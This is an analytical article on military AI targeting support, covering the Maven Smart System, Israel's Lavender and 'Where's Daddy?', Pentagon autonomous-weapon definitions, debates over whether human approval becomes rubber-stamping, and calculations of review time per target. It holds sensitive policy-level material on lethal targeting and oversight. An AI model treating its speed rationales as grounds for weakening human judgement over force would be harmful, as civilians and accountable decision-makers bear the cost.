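# AI targeting support as a step towards autonomous engagement

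## How AI supports targeting, and what makes a weapon autonomous

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force decides whom or what to attack, matches a weapon to the target, carries out the attack and checks the result. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in this process in two ways. A decision support system is software that gives people information, predictions or recommendations about targets, and a person decides whether to act on them. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and engages them (applies force to them) without further human intervention. The two can share the same sensors and image-recognition software, but they differ in whether a person makes a decision between the machine's identification of a target and the use of force.

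Most of the AI that armed forces have fielded for the use of force is decision support. Some people find this reassuring, while others see it as a step towards weapons that don't need a person to decide. The disagreement depends on what the software does at each stage of an attack and how governments define autonomous weapons.

### The targeting cycle

Armies and air forces set out this work in their doctrine as a targeting cycle, and each doctrine divides it a little differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several of them into four phases:

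1. Commanders set the objectives of the targeting effort.
2. Staffs develop targets: they identify candidates, put them on lists and choose a suitable means of attack for each.
3. Forces execute the mission, which means finding the target and attacking it.
4. Staffs assess whether the attack worked.

In practice the phases overlap, occur in reverse order or happen at once. Force is used only in the third phase, but the decision to use it can begin in any of the first three.

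Support software can be used in all four phases, though Blanchard and Bruun think its direct use in setting objectives is still mostly an aspiration. They find that uses have already been reported in the second phase. Some systems compare data on a person's habits, or "pattern of life", with data on people an army already suspects, and nominate those who resemble them as possible targets. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, that helps planners choose a munition. Some commentators think software that maps critical infrastructure could also help protect civilians, because planners could estimate harm to them better. During execution, software can track a target's location. The Israeli system "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a person they have already marked arrives at a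 given place. After the attack, software can contribute to damage assessments and after-action reports.

Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, execution. AI targeting support systems also operate in that phase, which is where the two are hardest to tell apart.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from targeting support software by the kind of decision that people make. People who field an autonomous weapon choose a general type of target in advance, such as radar transmitters, and the weapon then finds the particular transmitter. People who use support software choose the particular target themselves, such as a specific lorry on a specific road at that moment. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake by support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and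 acts on it, so that person is a safeguard to the extent that he or she can notice the error and reject it.

Targeting software affects the human decision well before anyone approves a strike. A system that ranks targets by priority influences which ones its user examines first and which ones go unexamined.

### Describing, predicting, recommending

Support software can describe, predict or recommend. It describes by filtering a mass of data and flagging the relevant parts, such as the vehicles in a satellite image. It predicts, for instance, where enemy troops will move next. It recommends by nominating a target or proposing a course of action. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system may perform any one of these functions without the others.

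None of this requires recent AI. Older "expert systems" ran on rules that programmers wrote. The current debate is about systems that use machine learning and large language models, which can combine many sources of data.

The three functions leave the user with different amounts of work. The user has to interpret a description and decide how to respond to it, but only has to approve a recommendation. In the reported cases, though, recommendation isn't clearly the function closest to autonomous attack. "Where's Daddy?", according to press accounts, only describes. It reports that a marked person has reached a place, at a moment when an attack can follow. The pattern-of-life systems predict that a person probably belongs to a particular group, and present that prediction to the user as a nomination.

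### One target in the Maven Smart System

The US military uses the Maven Smart System to display intelligence, manage targets and recommend which weapons to use. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen piece together how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The platform came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 over employee protests, and the software company Palantir then took it up. The platform's users now include the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, parts of the intelligence community and NATO allies. According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, they have also included authorised personnel at every level of certain Marine Corps commands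 since October 2026.

Suppose the target is a missile launcher parked at the edge of a field. A drone films it, and the video enters Maven alongside satellite images, radar data, signals intelligence and documents. *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources through the platform in 2024. Before Maven, analysts collected this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data.

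Next, a computer-vision model, which is software trained to recognise objects in images, finds the launcher in the video and labels it. A yellow box appears around the launcher on the user's screen. This step is description, in the terms above. The model need not be part of the platform, because Maven also displays labels from other AI systems in the wider programme, such as its automated target recognition.

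A human analyst then reviews and validates the label. CSIS describes this step as quick and straightforward but gives no figure for how often analysts reject a label.

Once the launcher is validated, the user selects it and asks what could hit it. An algorithm recommends and ranks aircraft or other "strike assets", which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. In doctrine, this recommendation step is weapon matching, which belongs to the second phase of the cycle, while the strike belongs to the third. In Maven, weapon matching and the strike are neighbouring steps on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections by hand from one to the next.

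The user then orders the strike from that screen. This is the approval step, where a person must authorise an attack on a recommended target. Afterwards, in the assessment phase, the user judges the strike's effect on the launcher from the same sensor feeds.

The platform has since added large language models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, and that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. These uses bring the platform close to the third function, prediction. When CSIS wrote, these features used Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

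According to ExecutiveGov's September 2026 report *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley listed logistics, force readiness and budget data among the platform's newer uses beyond targeting. Stanley also said that the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks.

Most of this account rests on Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and interviews with people who built or ran the programme. These sources are good evidence of what the software can do, but weaker evidence of how a tired targeting cell uses it during a war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but the figures it gives measure speed and output, not how often the targets were the right ones. One such figure is the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck with Maven's help on the first day of the war in Iran.

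### What the Pentagon counts as an autonomous weapon

States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Much of the debate instead borrows American definitions from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The wording here comes from the 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update it.

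The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The definition doesn't mention AI, so a weapon with simple sensors and fixed rules can meet it. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, arguably did. Blanchard and Bruun note that landmines sometimes count as autonomous weapons, but the directive excludes mines, along with cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems.

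An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It is still a type of autonomous weapon because it can fire without anyone's permission, though people often miss this.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may detect, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target in the final phase, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets.

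So the boundary depends on "target selection", which the directive defines as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Because of the words "for engagement", a machine can identify any number of potential targets without making the weapon autonomous. The weapon becomes autonomous when it can decide for itself which of them to attack.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch are a borderline case. The crew fires the missile towards an area, the missile's seeker (the sensor that guides it) switches on during the flight, and the missile homes in on what the seeker detects. Under the directive, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the probability that only the selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how well the crew judges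 the place and timing, and a missile of the same type fired carelessly would not count as semi-autonomous.

Groups of targets raise a similar difficulty. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Its glossary explicitly excludes general classes of targets and types such as one model of tank. "Any armored vehicle" is therefore too broad, though Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in an online journal of law and security policy, treats this only as an implication. In the article's other example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one as members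 of the original group.

Many writers instead sort weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous classes, but this is its own interpretation. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive's policy text or glossary, and the directive does not promise a human in the loop for every strike. It requires that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broader human involvement in how, when, where and why someone uses the weapon, rather than manual control of it, and US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

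The two main definitions also differ in that an autonomous weapon *can* select targets, while the makers or users of a semi-autonomous weapon *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Some weapons fit either definition, depending on how people set them up. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile system, which uses the same missile in two modes. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage, which fits the semi-autonomous definition. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without the operator, which fits the autonomous definition, and also the operator-supervised one if the crew can still stop it.

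Just Security gives the newer example of the Altius drones, made by the American defence company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision to engage. The public evidence for this is the company's own word. If the claim is accurate, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon because of design choices and operating procedure rather than technical limits.

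All three classes describe what a weapon does after someone activates it. Software that finds and ranks targets before activation has no class of its own, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and propose attacks would fit. If an officer approves a target that Maven proposed and a guided missile then hits it, the missile is still semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. The definition doesn't set a minimum time for that person to look at the target, or require them to know anything about it beyond what the screen shows.

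## The argument that decision support is a stage towards autonomous engagement

Under the Pentagon's definitions, an armed force can require human approval and still leave most of the deciding to software. Some critics argue that approval has already become a formality, and others that armed forces will eventually drop it. Defenders of the software reply that the approval step keeps it from being a weapon.

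### Four premises

In full, the critics' argument has four premises:

1. Review time, the time a person spends examining one recommended target before approving or rejecting it, shrinks as software recommends more targets.
2. People who are short of time approve what the machine recommends.
3. Recommendations already reach the weapon, so dropping the approval step is a small technical change.
4. No restraint outlasts the military advantage of speed.

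Most critics defend only some of these premises. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, concentrate on review time and deference. They argue that the shortage of time is inherent in nuclear early warning, because a missile typically lands less than thirty minutes after launch, but that commanders induce it in other settings. They rely on press investigations of the Israeli campaign in Gaza, which quoted a source who felt that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. An army can fix an induced shortage by adding reviewers or attacking fewer targets, so premise 1 describes how commanders tend to run these systems, not something the software forces them to do.

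Proponents of this argument say reviewers defer to the software partly to avoid blame. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a recommendation is held personally responsible, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. The recommendation is also already on the screen, whereas the reasons against it take effort to find. Both factors contribute to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, though the experiments proponents cite come from aviation and other time-critical work.

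*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that bias and compressed decision time "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping", meaning approval that adds no independent check. The claim concerns people who supervise a system that can act alone. Applying it to people who must approve an attack beforehand takes a further argument, because their distraction would delay an attack rather than let it through.

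Some experimental programmes bear on premise 3 because they connect support software to fire control, the systems that pass target data to a weapon, aim it and release it. Blanchard and Bruun note that the AI in these programmes can cue a weapon automatically for its user, which leaves less friction between a wrong output and harm. They don't claim that the remaining human step would be easy to remove.

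The best evidence that some planners expect premise 4 to hold comes from the US military. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. The new text describes a move from the current practice of humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

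That comes close to the critics' own account, in which support and autonomy are stages of the same development. But the chapter is about the future, and "may require" is conditional. It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

Restraints might fail because of competition. Ross Coffman, a retired American general who helped run the Army's modernisation command, said in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, an article on the military news site Task & Purpose, that adversaries are building weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. He cited no particular system as evidence. If he is right, a force that waits for approval risks losing to one that doesn't, and its commanders will feel that pressure whatever their policy.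 Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that human oversight becomes harder to restore as procurement commitments deepen. Premise 4 could therefore come true through spending decisions, without any commander choosing to abandon a rule.

### The case for approval as a lasting safeguard

The opposing argument starts from the law. States hold people responsible for legal judgements about attacks, and Blanchard and Bruun stress that nobody can transfer that responsibility to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon makes those judgements before activating it, and they may no longer hold when it attacks. The user of support software can make them about a particular target shortly before the strike.

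The international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives this point a firmer basis in the law of armed conflict, which obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty attaches to the actual person or object under attack, so it can't be fully discharged until a person or machine has identified that target. A commander who sends a weapon to look for a category of target therefore can't fully discharge the duty on activation, whereas a person who approves an identified target can, at least in principle. Removing the approval step would then shift part of a legal duty onto a machine, and an armed force would need its lawyers to accept that, even if the change took little code.

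Approval also involves more steps than premise 3 implies. In the NATO procedure that Sari describes, political leaders first limit which sets of targets staff may develop. Staff check the intelligence, and each target goes through a validation review to determine whether it is lawful. Officials then approve a prioritized list, and the crew must positively identify the target before engaging it. To remove every human decision, a force would have to dismantle several procedures carried out by different people. Targets that appear suddenly go through a shorter version of this process, which is closer to a single hurried approval.

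None of this guarantees that people use the opportunity. When Anthropic declined in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its language models for fully autonomous weapons, Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, objected that such a line treats a human who authorises force as the central safeguard. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, makes the same objection, that a person's presence doesn't ensure they exercise judgement suited to the situation. Still, the legal argument could be used against premise 4. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, records Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asking a panel whether the law of war "sets a speed limit". If applying the law takes human judgement, and judgement takes time, then commanders may not lawfully go as fast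 as the software allows, though no treaty states such a limit.

Defenders also cite speed, which critics expect to undermine their case. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that much of the information his staff collected went unused because they had too few analysts to process it. On his account, analysis was the bottleneck, and software can speed it up without changing the approval process. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave the pace in the war with Iran as 2,000 distinct targets in 96 hours. That is about one every three minutes across the whole force, under a policy that the Pentagon says leaves commanders in charge of every decision.

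Defenders can infer from this, though Votel doesn't, that support lowers the demand for autonomy. If software has already cut a process from hours to minutes, there is less to gain from removing the human from what remains. The inference holds where commanders want speed. But Blanchard and Bruun also list reach and persistence among the purposes of autonomous weapons, including in operations where the enemy blocks communications. Support software doesn't meet that demand, because no one at headquarters can approve a target for a drone whose radio link is jammed, however quickly they can analyse its video.

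Finally, defenders of decision support hold that it differs in kind from autonomous engagement. David Deptula, the retired general who was principal attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, distinguishes "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". The kill chain is the process of finding and striking a target. Frank Whitworth, when he directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, called the Maven Smart System a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Sari makes a legal version of the argument, in which support software by definition has "at least one human decision-making layer" between it and physical force.

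In a submission to the UN Secretary-General on the Asser Institute's website, Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo, Ingvild Bode and Elke Schwarz say they think the word "tool" is misleading. They call human control over decision-support systems "frequently superficial", because the software shapes what people attend to and how fast they must react. Defining a sharp line also does little to stop anyone from crossing it. For example, a Patriot missile crew crosses Deptula's line by switching from manual mode to auto-fire.

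### Already autonomous, or on the way there

Critics often conflate the conclusion that supported targeting is already autonomous in practice with the conclusion that it will become autonomous. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for steps to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are not de facto automated". This concern is about how people use systems that formally leave the decision to them. Blanchard and Bruun describe the same danger, that support software can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon whose operator passively approves its output. The revised American doctrine instead concerns the future of the systems themselves.

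The claim that targeting is already autonomous in all but name depends on premise 2, which critics usually explain by premise 1. If approvers add no independent check, the claim holds even where staff carry the target list to the air base on paper. Fire control and the durability of rules don't affect it. The claim fails wherever approvers catch a substantial share of the software's mistakes.

Even where it holds, "in all but name" leaves out the fact that the attacks stop if the approvers go home, which isn't true of a weapon that needs no permission. Commanders can also restore a real check by giving the approvers more time or a shorter list, without altering any weapon.

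To show that supported targeting *will become* autonomous, critics need premises 3 and 4, that a force can easily drop approval and that nothing stops it from wanting to. They don't need premises 1 and 2, because an army could remove its reviewers even if they were careful, and would have more reason to, since careful review is slow. Rubber-stamping adds a different motive, because people give up a check more easily once they have seen it catch nothing.

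The claim that targeting is already autonomous in all but name is hard to reconcile with the claim that armies will drop human review to save time. One Israeli source in the Gaza reports described spending about 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, four people could review 5,000 targets a day by working about seven hours each. An army would save little time by removing them, and would lose the people it would otherwise hold responsible. If each review takes an hour, removing it would save far more time, but then targeting isn't autonomous in all but name. Critics who make both claims need to show that armies have another reason to remove the review. Jammed communication links would be one, and so would targets that appear and vanish in less than 20 seconds.

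"Will become autonomous" is also ambiguous about what changes. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Such a command could field thousands of autonomous drones while a person still approves every strike that passes through Maven. Warfare would then have become more autonomous without decision support having been a stage towards it.

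### Five cases at the boundary

Whether an arrangement is still decision support depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. Sari compares the American directive's definition with two others. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "without human intervention". A June 2026 draft text by the chair of the UN expert group on the subject treats a weapon and its "functionally integrated technological components" as one system, and the test is whether that system can find, choose and attack a target while its operator does nothing.

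Suppose first that an officer approves fifty recommended targets with one click. Under the directive, weapons that then strike only those fifty are semi-autonomous, because a person selected each of them. The click also counts as human intervention under the other two definitions. The classification is the same even if the officer spent only five minutes on the list, or six seconds per target. That review time is relevant to the directive's separate requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not quantify. The classification would change if the software could add or swap targets after the click, because no one would have selected the new ones.

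If a timer replaced the click, so that the software ordered a strike on each target it had selected after two minutes unless a person objected, the weapon system would be autonomous under the directive. It would be classed as operator-supervised because someone could stop it. Yet a supervisor who studies one target for the full two minutes exercises far more judgement than the officer with the list of fifty. The definitions classify systems by what happens when the person does nothing, regardless of how carefully that person examines the targets. They also leave unclear which components belong to the weapon system. If the timer runs in headquarters software and an ordinary guided missile carries out the order, the missile itself doesn't select the target, so the classification depends on whether the software counts as part of the system. The UN draft comes closer to settling this, since it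 includes "functionally integrated" components.

In a third arrangement, a commander approves an area and a type of target in advance, such as any air-defence radar within ten kilometres of a bridge, and the weapon searches for one. This is autonomous engagement under all three definitions. The directive's allowance for a "specific target group" doesn't cover types of target, and the machine chooses the particular radar. Sari points out that even here both human and machine contribute to selection, since a person chose the category. He would put less weight on the word "select" and more on how operator and system divide the work.

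Engagements are harder to classify as autonomous or human-directed when the area is small and the time is short. If reconnaissance has just seen three tanks in a field and the weapon arrives a minute later, "any tank in this field" and "those three tanks" refer to the same objects. The classification then depends on the wording of the order, and no definition specifies how small the field must be for a human to count as having chosen the targets.

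A missile is semi-autonomous so long as it engages only what the pilot selected, but that selection may provide little human control when software supplied the target. NATO doctrine requires crews to identify a listed target positively before they attack it, by sight, electronic sensors or other means. A pilot who can see the target adds a check, but one who fires at coordinates beyond the horizon depends on whoever validated them earlier. If no one did, the decision to fire is the only one a human makes.

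The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska would classify this case differently. At the panel that Woodcock reported, she distinguished decision-support systems, whose output a human must turn into action, from decision-making systems, whose algorithm can connect data processing to the use of force, "whether or not there is a human in the loop". On her account, the software is decision support if the pilot enters the target by hand. If the software loads the target straight into the missile, it looks like a decision-making system, even though the pilot and the trigger are the same. Her test reflects the worry about premise 3, but it would also put many weapons with real human approval in the same category as weapons without it.

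The last case is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before diving on its target. An operator gives it a target and leaves it to search. The directive counts finding a target that a person has already chosen as guidance, so the munition remains semi-autonomous. The earlier Switchblade 600 is clearly semi-autonomous in this sense. According to Just Security, it could pursue a selected target after losing its data link, but operators piloted it until the final dive.

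The difficulty grows with the distance and time between the handover and the attack. Image-recognition software may be able to identify a model of tank but not to tell the chosen tank from another of the same model nearby. In practice, a munition that relies on such software attacks a type of tank, although its operator intended to hit one vehicle, and the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on that intention. Under Sari's reading of the verification duty, some of the checking would still be incomplete at launch, because the munition has not yet determined which object it will hit.

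Whether a system counts as decision support or as autonomous can also depend on disputed facts. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that the weapon had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that an operator carries out the weapon's precision strikes. Bode's policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* states that forces usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, but that some of these munitions appear able to apply force without it.

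### When a small step is a likely one

These cases differ only slightly in their technology, so an armed force that has reached one could probably build the next with little extra work. Some people argue from this that the force will soon take the next step, but whether it does depends on who has authority to order it and what they stand to gain or lose.

A capability for autonomous engagement can stay unused, or be used only in narrow roles, for a long time. According to their maker, Altius drones wait for an approval they don't technically need, so removing that approval would be a very small technical step. The Harpy appeared three decades ago, yet Just Security interprets current American policy as not authorising the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It also says there are no known reports that the US has deployed one, although the Pentagon hasn't directly denied doing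 so.

The argument is sound only if each step is likely given the ones before it, and any doubt about a step adds to the doubt about the conclusion. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that human approval would be easy to drop, and 70 per cent sure that no restraint would then hold, should be only about 49 per cent sure of the conclusion on those grounds (0.7 × 0.7). People who find each premise plausible tend to overlook this and call the outcome inevitable.

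The critics' argument is stronger because the choice recurs. A force that keeps human approval this year faces the same choice next year, perhaps in a worse war. If the chance of dropping approval were 5 per cent every year, the chance of it happening at least once in twenty years would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation is valid only if the years are independent. It also counts a single emergency use the same as a permanent change, although a force can restore approval afterwards, as a Patriot crew can switch back to manual mode. If several armed forces faced the choice at once, the chance that one of them would drop approval would be higher, but that would not make it general practice.

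The argument is strongest where each step makes the next easier and no one can identify the step that changed the nature of the practice. For example, an army that cuts review time from ten minutes per target to five, then to one, and then reviews fifty targets at a time crosses no line in the directive. No official has to sign anything that describes the change, and staff come to see each pace as normal and judge the next against it.

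Replacing the click with a timer is a different sort of change, even if it takes one line of code, because it moves the weapon into the autonomous class. For certain weapons in that class, the directive requires extra approval from top Pentagon officials. Someone has to make this change knowingly. The small-step argument therefore gives better support to the claim that human review will decay than to the claim that armed forces will abolish it.

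## How much time people have to review each target

Whether human review is decaying depends on how long people spend on each target, which armed forces rarely publish. They publish how many targets they strike and, less often, how many staff did the work. Dividing the staff's hours by the number of targets gives an upper limit on the average review time, because the staff also gather data, choose weapons and rest. A few people who reviewed targets have also told journalists how quickly they worked.

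### The published figures

The best-known staffing figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System. In 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS quotes this figure from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it covers efficiency but not the rate of wrong targets.

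Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one of the corps's operators estimated he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Some accounts give Maven's rate as 1,000 recommendations an hour. That number seems to come from the corps's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which Probasco recorded, so it is better not read as a measured rate.

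The wartime figures are larger but less informative about staffing. US Central Command says it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier number. Manson told Justin Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI", although Central Command credits AI tools with cutting some processes from days or hours to seconds.

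That pace didn't last. The Pentagon's AI chief counted 2,000 distinct targets after 96 hours, so the three days after the first averaged a little over 300 each. Manson recalled about 12,000 targets by early April, some 40 days into the war, which averages 300 a day. Brian Hudson's commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that AI found the target, or only that staff managed a long-known target on the platform.

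The shortest reported review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and reviewing dozens a day. The officers also said the army knew from manually checking a sample that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten.

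The Israeli military denied that it used any AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but less over review, since an army can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Outsiders can't check either account against records.

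The officer's description also suggests that the number of targets didn't force the pace, since forty reviews of 20 seconds take about 13 minutes a day. More likely, he had other duties or his superiors didn't want approvals to take longer.

### Why one calculation gives 72 seconds and another 29 minutes

Suppose 20 reviewers face 1,000 recommendations an hour. Each recommendation then gets 72 seconds of one person's time. If 20 people instead share 1,000 targets over 24 hours, and all of them work the whole time, each target gets about 29 minutes of one person's time. Nobody has reported a 20-person cell handling either workload in a war.

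The second result is 24 times the first because the same number of people review the same number of items over a day instead of an hour. Critics who warn of seconds per target are usually describing a peak, while officials who describe careful review can point to an average. If the recommendations arrive in bursts, both can be right about the same cell on the same day.

Struck targets also differ from recommendations because they have already passed review. If staff strike one recommendation in ten, then 1,000 struck targets imply 10,000 recommendations, and the 29 minutes per target become about three minutes per recommendation. If the 20 people work 12-hour shifts, that alone cuts the 29 minutes to about 14. But nothing suggests that only 20 people worked on the Iran strikes. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. If 200 of them had shared the first day's targets around the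 clock, each target could have received almost five hours of staff time.

The operator's account allows a rough check of the hourly claim. Eighty targets an hour leaves 45 seconds for each, and 30 an hour leaves two minutes. If twenty people share 1,000 recommendations an hour, each must handle 50, which is between the operator's two speeds. The corps's goal is therefore plausible in terms of speed, provided that each review takes no more than about 72 seconds.

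A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a box on a screen contains a missile launcher, but a lawful attack must also be proportionate. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note on targeting software, Dorsey (2025) argues that commanders must weigh the two through contextual judgement, and that software tends to replace the weighing with a number. Her example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a preset number of expected civilian deaths that armed forces use in deciding who may approve a strike. A reviewer can compare an estimate of civilian deaths with the cutoff in seconds, but needs longer to judge whether the estimate is right or whether the target is worth those deaths.

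Dorsey makes a legal argument and doesn't measure how commanders behave. She accepts that the same software can help protect civilians. Staff can estimate civilian harm hours before the strike, which leaves the last reviewer less to judge. But a fast final review then depends on someone else having taken the time to review the target earlier.

### What dropping the approval step would save

Removing the approval step saves at most the time that approval takes. The table shows this maximum saving for each of the review times above. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the other steps between detecting a target and striking it take 20 minutes in total, and that one reviewer handles each target.

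| Review time per target | Where the figure comes from | Staff time to review 1,000 targets | Review as a share of the time to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The officer's account of Lavender | 5.6 hours | 2% |
| 45 seconds | Operator with Maven, 80 an hour | 12.5 hours | 4% |
| 72 seconds | 20 reviewers, 1,000 an hour | 20 hours | 6% |
| 2 minutes | Operator without Maven, 30 an hour | 33 hours | 9% |
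| 29 minutes | 20 people, 1,000 a day | 480 hours | 59% |

Time pressure is much more likely to shorten reviews than to remove them. A 29-minute approval takes up most of the time to strike, but shortening it to 72 seconds recovers about 96 per cent of the time that abolishing it would save, and the weapon stays semi-autonomous. When a review lasts only 20 seconds, there is almost no time left to save.

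By the figures reported for Lavender, proper review would have taken little staff time. At 20 seconds each, officers could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or three working days for ten people. Ten minutes each would have taken about 6,200 hours, or less than four weeks for 20 people working 12-hour days. If one name in ten was wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and ten-minute reviews that caught every error would have taken about an hour and 40 minutes of work for each person removed. Real reviewers would miss some errors, and some targets may have moved during the review. Still, these hours are few for an army at war, which supports the view that such shortages of time result from commanders' choices.

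This arithmetic fails in two situations. One is when the radio link is jammed. A weapon that needs approval must then wait until the link returns, which may never happen, so autonomy saves the whole mission.

The other is a salvo, when many targets appear together and form a queue. Suppose that 100 attack drones appear at once and five reviewers need 20 seconds for each. The last drone is approved after 400 seconds, nearly seven minutes. If the drones are three minutes away, the reviewers clear only 45 in time. Twelve reviewers could clear all 100, so a well-staffed force can keep up with this salvo. But if the attack arrives in 15 seconds, no review finishes in time, however many reviewers there are, and the time saved decides whether the defence works at all.

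Both situations give an armed force a real reason to remove the human decision, but they arise mostly in air defence and in operations out of radio contact, and much less when staff work through target lists with Maven.

### Checks before the last click

Defenders of the current system object that the time spent on the final click is the wrong measure of review. Armed forces distinguish deliberate targets, which they select in advance, from those that appear during operations. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe the American procedure for deliberate targets. Central Command maintains a target list that the United States has built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems to have changed, they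 can ask for a closer comparison of satellite images.

For such targets, dividing the first day's 1,000 strikes by 24 hours gives almost no information about how long anyone spent reviewing each one. Strikes then fell to about 300 a day, which is consistent with a force that started with a prepared list and worked through it, though commanders could have slowed down for other reasons.

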